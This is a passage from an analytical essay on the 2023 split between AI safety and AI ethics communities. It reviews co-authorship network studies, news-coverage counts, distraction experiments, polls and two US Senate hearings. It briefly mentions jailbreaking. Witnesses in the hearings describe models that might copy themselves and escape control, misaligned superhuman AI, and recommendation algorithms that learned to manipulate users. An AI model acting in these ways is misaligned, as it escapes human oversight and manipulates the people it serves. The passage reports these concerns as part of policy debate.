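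These lists still don't measure how far apart the safety and ethics communities were. Both texts came from the safety side, so the lists can show divisions among people who might sign such a text, but the critics are missing from them. Looking at papers, which both communities write, helps show whether the two mix.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept the 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They then drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together. To make the network dense enough to analyse, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

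Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join people of the same kind. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara study AI safety, while Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe study AI ethics. Ann, Ben and Cara have each written with the other two, which makes three ties. Xavier has written with Yasmin, and Yasmin with Zoe, which makes two more. Cara has also written with Xavier. Five of the six ties are within a group, so homophily is 5/6, or 83 per cent. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, we would expect about 40 per cent, because six of the 15 possible pairs are within a group.

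Of the four ties that involve safety researchers, three are between safety researchers (75 per cent). Of the three that involve ethics researchers, two are between ethics researchers (67 per cent).

Roytburg and Miller's real figures are very similar, at 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

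That conclusion is hard to square with their own classification of the authors, which came out as follows.

| Authors with at least two papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 1,233 | 27.0% |
| Ethics only | 1,003 | 22.0% |
| Mixed | 2,328 | 51.0% |

The three homophily figures seem to include no ties to mixed authors, who should account for many of the ties if they make up half the authors. For every 100 ties between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, a rate of 73.5 per cent implies 277 ties among safety researchers, and a rate of 68.2 per cent implies 214 among ethics researchers. That makes 491 internal ties out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, which is exactly the overall figure without counting any ties to mixed authors.

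Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either dropped the mixed authors from this calculation or counted each of them on the side they leaned towards. If they dropped them, the 83.1 per cent covers fewer than half of the researchers in the network, and only those who had never crossed over. If they assigned them to a side, many of the "exclusive" researchers were in fact mixed authors.

Another problem is that some homophily is built into the method, because an author's label comes from the author's papers and co-authors share a paper. If Ann and Ben had only ever written with each other, they would automatically get the same label. Some homophily would therefore probably appear between any two research topics, even if their researchers get on well. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random 1,000 times, and the real network was much more divided than the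 shuffled ones. This rules out coincidence, but it doesn't correct for the built-in homophily, because shuffling also separates the labels from the papers they came from.

### How keywords sort people

The labels depend on two lists of keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. A paper that matches only safety keywords counts as pure safety, and a paper that matches at least one from each list counts as mixed. Authors get their labels the same way, based on all their papers combined.

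Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had labelled by hand and found that the keywords let in far too much irrelevant work, with false-positive rates of 41.3 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. They added a language model to remove papers on other subjects. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. But the model was used only to decide whether a paper belonged in the study, and the keywords still determined whether it was counted as safety or ethics.

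Some of those decisions are odd. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "AI transparency" are safety keywords, but "transparency" is an ethics keyword, even though all four terms are largely about finding out why a system did what it did.

Both keyword lists include forms of misuse. "AI misuse", "AI weaponization" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) count as safety, while "disinformation", "deepfakes" and "online harassment" count as ethics. A paper about how propagandists jailbreak chatbots to produce disinformation would therefore count as mixed, even if it was not meant to connect the two communities. The lists reflect the field fairly in this respect, since both communities study deliberate abuse but usually have different abusers in mind.

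The 51 per cent figure needs as much caution as the 83.1 per cent figure. Someone with nine papers on reward hacking and one passing reference to hate speech counts as mixed, just like someone who divides their time equally between the two subjects. People who write more also have more chances to use words from both lists. Only about 9 per cent of authors with a single paper are mixed, which is close to the share of mixed papers. Many of the 2,328 mixed authors may therefore have spent very little time on one of the two subjects.

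### How fragile the bridges are

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections between the communities depend on very few people. They looked at the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. In the example above, the chain from Ann to Yasmin runs through Cara and Xavier. In the real network, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of such chains, and the top 1 per cent lie on 58 per cent. (The paper's abstract attributes the figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results are about authors.)

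When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the top 5 per cent still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from scientific collaboration in general, where a few people with many co-authors connect everyone else, rather than from a quarrel over AI.

Their numbers do not support their further claim that connectivity falls far faster in the real network than in the randomised ones when the best-connected authors are removed. After the removal of 200 authors, the share of chains through the top 5 per cent falls by about the same amount in the real network (from 88.1 to 50.8 per cent) as in the network with shuffled labels (from 86.4 to 47.5 per cent). It falls much further, from 77 to 18.3 per cent, in a network with randomly rewired ties.

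Their better evidence for a divide is that 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, against 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. Being on opposite sides therefore seems to make a connection less likely. But only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers can reach each other within five steps, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a route that short to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. AI ethics looks more like a loose collection of small groups than a closed camp.

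The study is good evidence that the two subjects have somewhat separate circles of co-authors, but Roytburg and Miller's claims about politics are weaker. To show that the communities share some concerns, they cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" together with the founding of DAIR, the institute that published the best-known attack on the pause letter.

### More than one line of disagreement

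In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that the two-camp picture is a caricature. They write "Ethics" and "Alignment" with capital letters to mark them as stereotypes, and argue that people's views vary along many dimensions. For example, people disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether anyone can still steer the technology or competition has already determined its course.

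The names in the table support them. Altman and Tegmark both took the risk of extinction seriously, but Altman ran one of the companies that Tegmark wanted to stop. LeCun and Bender both dismissed the risk, but they disagreed just as much about the companies. A single scale from "ethics" to "safety" would have to put LeCun next to Bender. Distinguishing these four people takes at least two questions: whether AI might escape human control, and whether the companies building it deserve any trust.

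Other groups fit neither stereotype. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter whose signatories rejected both talk of "evil robot overlords" and the pause. BCS had called the pause unrealistic and said it would help "bad actors", using the risk of misuse as a reason to keep building AI. Bristow and colleagues add open-source developers, security professionals, investors and people in poorer countries, among others, and note that the political left and right are each divided over whether uncontrollable AI is a serious risk.

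But a long list of questions does not prove that the answers are independent. Voters differ on dozens of issues, yet political scientists can predict many of their answers from one or two. Bristow and colleagues admit that positions on their questions may correlate with the familiar divide, and they did not survey anyone to find out how strongly. Their acknowledgements do not name the people who commented on the draft, because of the "sensitivity of the topic", which suggests that some of those people had something to lose by appearing in a paper about getting along.

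Bristow and colleagues also think that one disagreement matters more than most, which is whether people will eventually build machines they cannot control. The Alignment side expects this to happen, while the Ethics side thinks it very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues say this disagreement affects arguments about urgency, money and regulation, and even whether each side believes the other is sincere. Deliberate misuse is not among the main differences they describe. The closest topic they discuss is whether openly released models will be dangerous, which they treat as one of many issues that can divide people in the same supposed camp.

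## What did the press carry, and did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Most people who heard about the quarrel between AI safety advocates and AI ethics critics heard about it from the news. According to the distraction hypothesis, extinction took up a large part of news coverage of AI, and present harms got less attention as a result. Researchers have checked the first claim by counting articles and the second by showing people headlines and asking what worried them. Most of the evidence goes against the critics, though one experimental result fits their argument well.

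### Six months either side of ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, gathered articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The articles dated from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, with the release of ChatGPT in the middle. Removing duplicates and irrelevant pages left 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, in 49,120 sentences.

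The researchers used the word "frame" as linguists do, which is narrower than Entman's sense. A semantic frame is a kind of situation with roles for people and things to fill. The verb "warn" brings up a frame with a speaker and a topic. In a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic. A program labelled about 420,000 frames in the 49,120 sentences. The researchers then checked the common ones by hand and picked out those related to danger, including risk, deception, weapons and crime.

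Danger frames appeared in 37.7 per cent of articles before ChatGPT and 44.8 per cent afterwards. Some of that rise may be because the later articles mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave danger frames more chances to appear. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, which longer discussions of AI can't explain.

The amount of coverage changed far more than its tone. The 18 sites went from 132 articles a month to 842. At those rates, the number of articles a month with at least one danger frame rose from about 50 to about 377. A reader who felt surrounded by alarming stories about AI in the spring of 2023 was therefore right, because there were more than seven times as many of them, even though their share of the coverage had risen by only seven percentage points. (Google, which the researchers used to find articles,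 may favour recent ones, so the real growth could be somewhat smaller.)

Two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, to find out what the danger was and whether AI caused it. A count of frames cannot show this, since a report of AI helping the police to catch fraudsters also mentions crime. One annotator judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent.

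The increase seems to have come mainly from mentions of particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, which are fairly mundane forms of misuse. The second source was talk of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no further explanation, which roughly doubled on both annotators' counts. Like the extinction statement, those sentences left out the cause. The statement cannot have prompted them, though, because the collection ends the day after the Center for AI Safety published it. The study covers the two months after the pause letter and almost none of the reaction to the extinction statement.

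### Opinion pages in Sweden

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, a period that includes the summer after the extinction statement. A search for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" found 318 articles, most of which mentioned the subject only in passing. Three of the researchers read the remaining 74 and sorted them by whether risk was central to the argument. They counted a risk as short-term if it was a concrete, present problem, and as long-term if it was hypothetical or threatened humanity's existence.

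Of the 74 Swedish pieces, 32 made no argument about risk, 31 were about short-term risk and 11 were about long-term risk. Pieces about short-term risk also increased faster after ChatGPT's release. Bruinsma and his colleagues write in their introduction that "much media attention has focused" on long-term risk and fears of extinction, but they found the opposite in Sweden.

In Sweden, the case for worrying about extinction came mainly from a few academics. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. No computer scientist, politician or campaigning organisation wrote any. The politicians who would vote on any law wrote nine pieces that did not discuss risk and three that discussed short-term risk.

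One article in the sample argues for the distraction hypothesis. On 18 February 2023, a month before the date on the pause letter, the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten carried an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it carried a piece whose headline translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of the study's authors, had co-written the second piece, so she left it to a colleague to code.

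The study is small, and the arguments editors chose to print on opinion pages may differ a good deal from what their reporters covered.

### Larger counts, to October 2024

The biggest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They collected English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and managed to download 42,853 of them. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that reported harm from AI, summarise each harm and categorise it. That left 16,312 articles. The percentages below are shares of those articles, not of all AI coverage, and they add up to more than 100 because one article can report several harms.

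| Category | Share of articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Economic damage such as lost jobs (25.3%), deception and manipulation (18.5%) |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy (13.6%), discrimination and bias (13.0%) |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, instructions for making weapons |
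| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control, systems that act against human interests |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining for hardware |

North America was close to the average, with 50.9 per cent for societal risk and 6.7 per cent for existential risk. Existential risk had its highest share in Europe, at 9.0 per cent. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the press was more concerned with tangible present risks than with superintelligence.

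Comparing 50.9 per cent with 6.7 per cent is a little unfair, because the "societal" category is very broad. It includes job losses, fake news, election interference and unstable financial markets, and some of these are deliberate misuse. Discrimination, the harm that critics of the extinction statement mentioned most readily, appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, less than twice the figure for existential risk. Environmental damage, one of the main complaints in *Stochastic Parrots*, got about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. The critics who cared most about carbon and water had some reason to feel overlooked, though the societal harms in the top row, such as job losses and fake news, got far more coverage than extinction.

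When the researchers checked GPT-4o's work against 1,060 summaries that two of them had sorted by hand, they found it had put 14.6 per cent in a plainly wrong category. An error of that size could move existential risk's share of the coverage a few points up or down from 7 per cent, but could not raise it to half.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later paper by the same team, is more useful for comparing misuse with misalignment. It covers 12,385 articles from six countries and uses different categories, including one for "malicious actors and misuse". That category, which includes disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation, appeared in 31.1 per cent of the American articles and 38.0 per cent of the British ones, and was the most common category in Britain. The corpus overlaps with the earlier paper's, so the two do not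 confirm each other independently.

Misalignment had no category of its own. The closest, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0 per cent of the American articles. That category also covered chatbots that worked badly, so stories about machines with aims of their own must have made up a smaller share. The American press, like the British, therefore covered misuse much more often than misalignment.

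Left and right could agree that misuse was a serious danger, but each saw the other as the culprit. Right-leaning American outlets reported misuse more than any others, in 43.1 per cent of their articles, and many of those articles warned that the government would "make AI woke" or use it to suppress conservative opinion. Left-leaning outlets came second, at 36.2 per cent, and warned that AI would spread far-right propaganda and false claims of voter fraud. Very few of their articles were about terrorists and biological weapons. A coalition against misuse would be easier to build around terrorists, whom nobody defends, than around the propaganda that newspapers mostly wrote about.

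Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also disagreed about what makes an AI system unsafe. Those on the left wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to trick, while those on the right wrote about systems capable enough to cause mass harm or extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan disagreed with the Future of Life Institute in roughly the same way.

### Why extinction seemed to be everywhere

If these counts are right, the talk of extinction that Nature's editors and the AI ethics critics complained about in 2023 took up a small part of the news. Their complaint still had a basis, and there are several good explanations for why it doesn't match the counts.

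The counts leave out newspapers that people in the debate were reading. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, and Allaham and colleagues could not download most articles behind a paywall. Ryazanov and colleagues had a good reason, since they wanted to know what the general public saw, but they conceded that the excluded papers might influence expert debate as much or more. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. Magalhães and Smit found that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or the climate were a common theme in all three papers. They did not report how common, so their finding can't be compared with the 6.7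 percent figure. But a professor or a minister's adviser who read such papers every day would have seen these comparisons often.

Counts also give a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. Some articles about extinction also count towards other categories. The BBC's report on the extinction statement had extinction in its headline and listed misinformation and the concentration of power further down. A coder who followed Allaham's method would have recorded it under both existential and societal risk, although most readers would have remembered only the headline. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) notes, citing a study of British news headlines, that alarmist coverage often took up existential themes. Coverage may well have seemed more apocalyptic to people who skimmed headlines than it does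 in an automated analysis of whole articles.

Timing probably explains a good deal too. Allaham and colleagues averaged over 34 months, which hides any burst of interest. To take an invented example, if existential risk appeared in 40 per cent of the relevant articles for two months in the spring of 2023 and in 5 per cent for the other 32 months, with the same number of articles each month, the average would be just over 7 per cent, almost exactly what they found. The true pattern may have been much flatter. But a low average is compatible with extinction dominating the news for a few weeks, and the critics wrote most of their replies in those weeks.

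This leaves room for a weaker version of the critics' complaint. Extinction may have led the news while several governments were deciding what to do about AI, and may have done so in the papers officials read. But the counts rule out the stronger version, that the press as a whole stopped covering present harms.

### Three experiments on distraction

Newspapers can report extensively on discrimination by AI and still leave readers thinking about extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once.

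In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone similar across the groups. Everyone then assessed existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

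Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, which stops researchers from picking a convenient one afterwards. They included the distraction hypothesis each time. If it was right, people who read about catastrophe should have rated the immediate harms lower.

In the first experiment, readers shown headlines about catastrophe rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on average than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Moving 28 in every 100 readers up by one point would produce the same difference. This is 7 per cent of the length of the scale, a modest but real effect for five headlines. The third experiment found nearly the same effect, 0.25 points.

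The next table shows what the same headlines did to people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
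| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. But anyone who tests 69 hypotheses against that threshold should expect three or four to fall below it by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the threshold. If reading about catastrophe had any effect, it made people slightly more worried about what AI could do in general. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. Its p-value of 0.051 is so close to the 0.05 threshold that missing it means little. A fall is also what we would expect if talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. Impact ratings measure how much something would matter,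 and a biased hiring program may look small next to the end of humanity.

The third experiment, designed partly to check such results, had more participants, used the same scale and found a slight rise. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points, less than 2 per cent of the length of the scale. The second experiment included British people, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas in the third everyone rated them all. Either difference might explain why the fall disappeared, or the original fall may have been chance. Any effect on perceived impact is probably small and may well be zero. Hoes and Gilardi are more definite in their title than in their results, where they report finding no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

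Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. Critics had feared that warnings about extinction would displace concern about immediate harms, but that concern turned out to be the stronger of the two.

The experiments leave out an important part of the critics' argument, which is that attention and money are limited. Someone can rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, but cannot read two newspapers at once or give the same pound to two charities. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. And the participants saw five headlines once. Several months of similar headlines could have a larger effect, or people could get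 bored and stop noticing them.

A smaller study had already found that single news items could raise fear of extinction. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos and questioned them before and after. Yudkowsky's article in Time raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question twice in a few minutes can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear. The Observatory also did not ask about present harms, so the study supports the obvious part of the distraction hypothesis, that coverage of extinction raises fear of it, but does not test the disputed part, that such coverage reduces concern about present harms.

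Neither study compares misuse with misalignment. Hoes and Gilardi describe existential risk as AI that eludes human control, which is misalignment, but their category of immediate risks mixes present harm with misuse by combining biased decisions with misinformation and deepfake pornography. A proper comparison would change only the cause of the disaster, just as Kahneman and Tversky kept the disease the same. One group might read about a pathogen made by terrorists with a chatbot's help, and another about the same pathogen released by an AI system for its own purposes. Both groups could then divide a fixed budget between several remedies, which would also require them to choose between priorities, as ratings do not.

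### Searches, followers and grants

An analysis posted online in late 2023 looked at that year's Google searches, Twitter followers and charitable grants, and found little sign that concern about extinction had hurt people focused on current harms. Its author worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction.

He needed to separate the effect of extinction talk on searches from the effect of general excitement about AI. He assumed that interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and present harms, and that nothing else affects both. If so, any connection that remains after allowing for general interest must be the effect of one on the other. He measured the effects in standard deviations, which describe how far a series typically varies from its average.

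When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender rose by an estimated 0.4 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and searches for "copyright" by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Copyright is a poor measure because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

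The author admitted that his assumption was false, because other things surely affect both kinds of search. A newspaper article that quotes a warning about extinction and then Bender's reply will lead readers to look up both. Her 0.4 may therefore reflect that the quarrel drew attention to everyone in it. That is somewhat reassuring for the critics, but people who search for Bender because she called someone's fears ridiculous may not go on to read about training data.

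Follower counts have the same weakness. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, all had sudden jumps in Twitter followers around the time extinction was in the news.

Funding is stronger evidence against crowding out. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, an increase from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of this money may have been planned before the extinction statement appeared, and we cannot know how much the critics would have raised without it. But organisations working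 on present harms were clearly not running out of money because donors had turned to extinction risk.

### What Americans thought of the two texts

Pollsters asked Americans about both texts within days of their release. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that this gave only one side. YouGov asked again a few days later, using three versions of the question, each put to about a third of a sample of 1,000. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled Americans on the pause later in April, with an argument from each side, and on the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June.

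| Poll | What people responded to | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | A pause, with the leaders' fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same wording | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | A pause, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | A pause, with arguments from both sides | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | A pause, with leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |
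| Rethink Priorities, June | The extinction statement | 59% | 26% |

The wording made little difference in YouGov's second poll. With about 330 people for each version, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. The figure for the same question fell eight points between YouGov's first poll and its second, a larger difference than any change of wording produced.

Rethink Priorities' two polls offer the best comparison between the pause letter and the extinction statement, because both used the same online panel and statistical adjustments. About a quarter of Americans opposed each text. The heads of the big laboratories had signed only the extinction statement, but the public seems to have treated both texts as much the same request to be careful. Support for the extinction statement was eight points higher, which may only be because people agree more readily to make something a priority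 than to stop something.

AI Impacts, which collected polls on a pause, lists one by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov in which 49 per cent supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. AI Impacts warns that the AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, and that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda too.

All this support was shallow. In June, 68 per cent of Americans worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, according to Rethink Priorities. That figure had hardly changed since April, even though Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the extinction statement came out in those six weeks. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. In the same poll, 48 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31 per cent expected more harm.

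The public sounded far more frightened when YouGov asked about extinction. Forty-six per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, which put AI fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Yet only 43 per cent of the same people were concerned about the human race ending for any reason. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also be worried that humanity will end. Naming a cause makes a danger easier to imagine, and so more frightening. This small framing effect is one reason to be suspicious of any headline that gives the percentage of people who fear AI.

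Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the reasons some people offered for rejecting the extinction statement. Many said that other threats were more imminent, and 23.4 per cent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, though some of those thought it posed other risks. Another 8.8 per cent said that people would keep AI under control. The first objection sounds like the AI ethics critics', but the more imminent threats may not have involved AI.

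### Public concern and legislators' time

The distraction hypothesis was mainly about the attention of policymakers rather than public opinion. When Sarah Myers West said that the pause letter distracted from regulation and enforcement, she was talking about work that a few hundred legislators and officials do. Unlike people answering a survey, they have to choose which subjects to work on.

Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and planned to spend them all on discrimination and workers' rights. If warnings about extinction persuade it to spend eight of those days on extinction risk, present harms lose eight days, even if every member still considers them just as serious. But the warnings might instead persuade parliament to give AI thirty days. If half of those go to extinction risk, present harms get fifteen, five more than before. The distraction hypothesis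 holds only in the first case, but a survey of voters would give the same results in both.

Pressure from voters was also too weak to determine what their representatives did about AI. Politicians who know that two-thirds of the public hardly worry about AI can take up misuse, misalignment or discrimination, or leave the subject alone, without much risk to their seats. That gives more influence to whoever can get a meeting with them, perhaps one of a few professors in Sweden or the head of an AI company in Washington.

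Laws don't simply follow what the public wants, either. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* cites research in which American voters considered AI's society-wide risks more likely and more serious than AI experts did, although both groups wanted regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public preferences, found that several prominent approaches to regulating AI still differed from what people wanted. Its findings suggest that letting companies regulate themselves is likely to meet more resistance than rules that put public safety first, give governments authority and involve international coordination.

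## What did governments take from each framing in 2023?

Near the end of a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley listed the dangers of AI he had noted: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He then asked the witnesses whether the signatories of the pause letter were right. Governments did a lot about AI over the next six months, but this was one of the few occasions when an official visibly responded to one of the public texts. We know that most of the government action came after those texts, but not whether they influenced it.

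### Two hearings in the Senate

The witnesses gave the pause little support. Gary Marcus had signed the letter, but he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He cared less about pausing research than about stopping companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review. Sam Altman said "the frame of the letter is wrong". He thought a model should have to pass safety tests, and that nobody would know what to do when the six-month pause ended. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, doubted that a pause was practical.

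The Future of Life Institute had also sent the senators a memorandum dated the day before, and the chair, Richard Blumenthal, put it into the record. The institute was therefore trying to influence the senators, but the memorandum is no evidence that it succeeded.

Present harms took up most of the hearing. Blumenthal opened by playing an AI-generated copy of his voice reading a statement ChatGPT had written about bias and disinformation. Several senators regretted that Congress had been too slow to regulate social media. They asked about songwriters' royalties, local newspapers and false information about polling places.

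Blumenthal brought up extinction but turned it into a question about jobs. He quoted Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what his worst fear was. Altman replied that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, but did not describe any.

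Altman was more specific with Senator John Kennedy, who asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, intentionally or not, use AI to kill everybody. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, and tests that models would have to pass before release. Kennedy had asked about dangerous people, but Altman's example was a test for a dangerous model, one that could copy itself and escape "into the wild". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should make a licence compulsory, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people or to help create new biological agents.

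By the second hearing, on 25 July, the extinction statement was eight weeks old, and all three witnesses had signed it. In the record of that session, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal sounds much more worried about machines. He said that the "science fiction image" of a device out of control had gripped the public, and that many experts besides the three witnesses had mentioned an existential threat. He may well have been thinking of the extinction statement, but he didn't name it. He said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen."

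The table compares what five witnesses at the two hearings told the senators.

| Witness | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, May | Personalised disinformation before elections; help with new biological agents | Test whether a model can copy itself and escape |
| Gary Marcus, May | Criminals creating "counterfeit people"; outsiders interfering in elections | Worth planning for, but the hearing had "hardly talked at all" about long-term risk |
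| Dario Amodei, July | Large-scale biological attacks, possibly within two or three years | A longer-term danger from truly autonomous systems |
| Yoshua Bengio, July | People cheaply retraining public models as trolls; malicious use of powerful systems | Superhuman AI that is misaligned with human values; research on defences against it |
| Stuart Russell, July | Disinformation tailored to each voter; help for terrorists | His main subject; a compulsory off-switch for systems that copy themselves |

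Amodei, the head of Anthropic, emphasised misuse. He divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term misuse, and long-term threats from autonomous systems, and spent his opening remarks on the medium term because it combined "imminence and severity". His company had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. Anthropic found that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei expected later systems to fill in all of them. He gave the senators no measurements in those remarks to support his forecast.

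Bengio gave equal weight to misuse, in which malicious people could cause severe harm intentionally, and misalignment, in which an AI system could cause it unintentionally. He recommended that governments consider four things: who has access to a system, whether it is aligned, how intellectually powerful it is, and how much it can do in the world. Restricting access mainly prevents misuse, while alignment mainly prevents loss of control. The other two factors affect both risks, so a legislator could limit what an AI system can do without deciding whether misuse or misalignment was the greater danger.

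Russell had researched control for a decade. In his written testimony (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*), he asked how people could "maintain power, forever" over entities more powerful than themselves. But he also told the senators about misalignment that had already happened. Social media companies had trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms had learned to manipulate users. He wanted regulators to recall any system that broke the rules, whether by defaming someone or by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, which an AI ethics critic could also have supported.

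Hawley, a conservative Republican, used the present-harms framing about as forcefully as any AI ethics critic. He put into the record a newspaper article about Kenyan workers who had been paid an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. He described the "true nightmare" as a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to stop AI companies from claiming Section 230 immunity, which shields social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post.

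The second hearing still covered present harms, despite the talk of extinction. But neither panel included an AI ethics critic, so the senators took up many of the critics' subjects with company executives, AI safety advocates and Marcus.

### The extinction statement in official speeches

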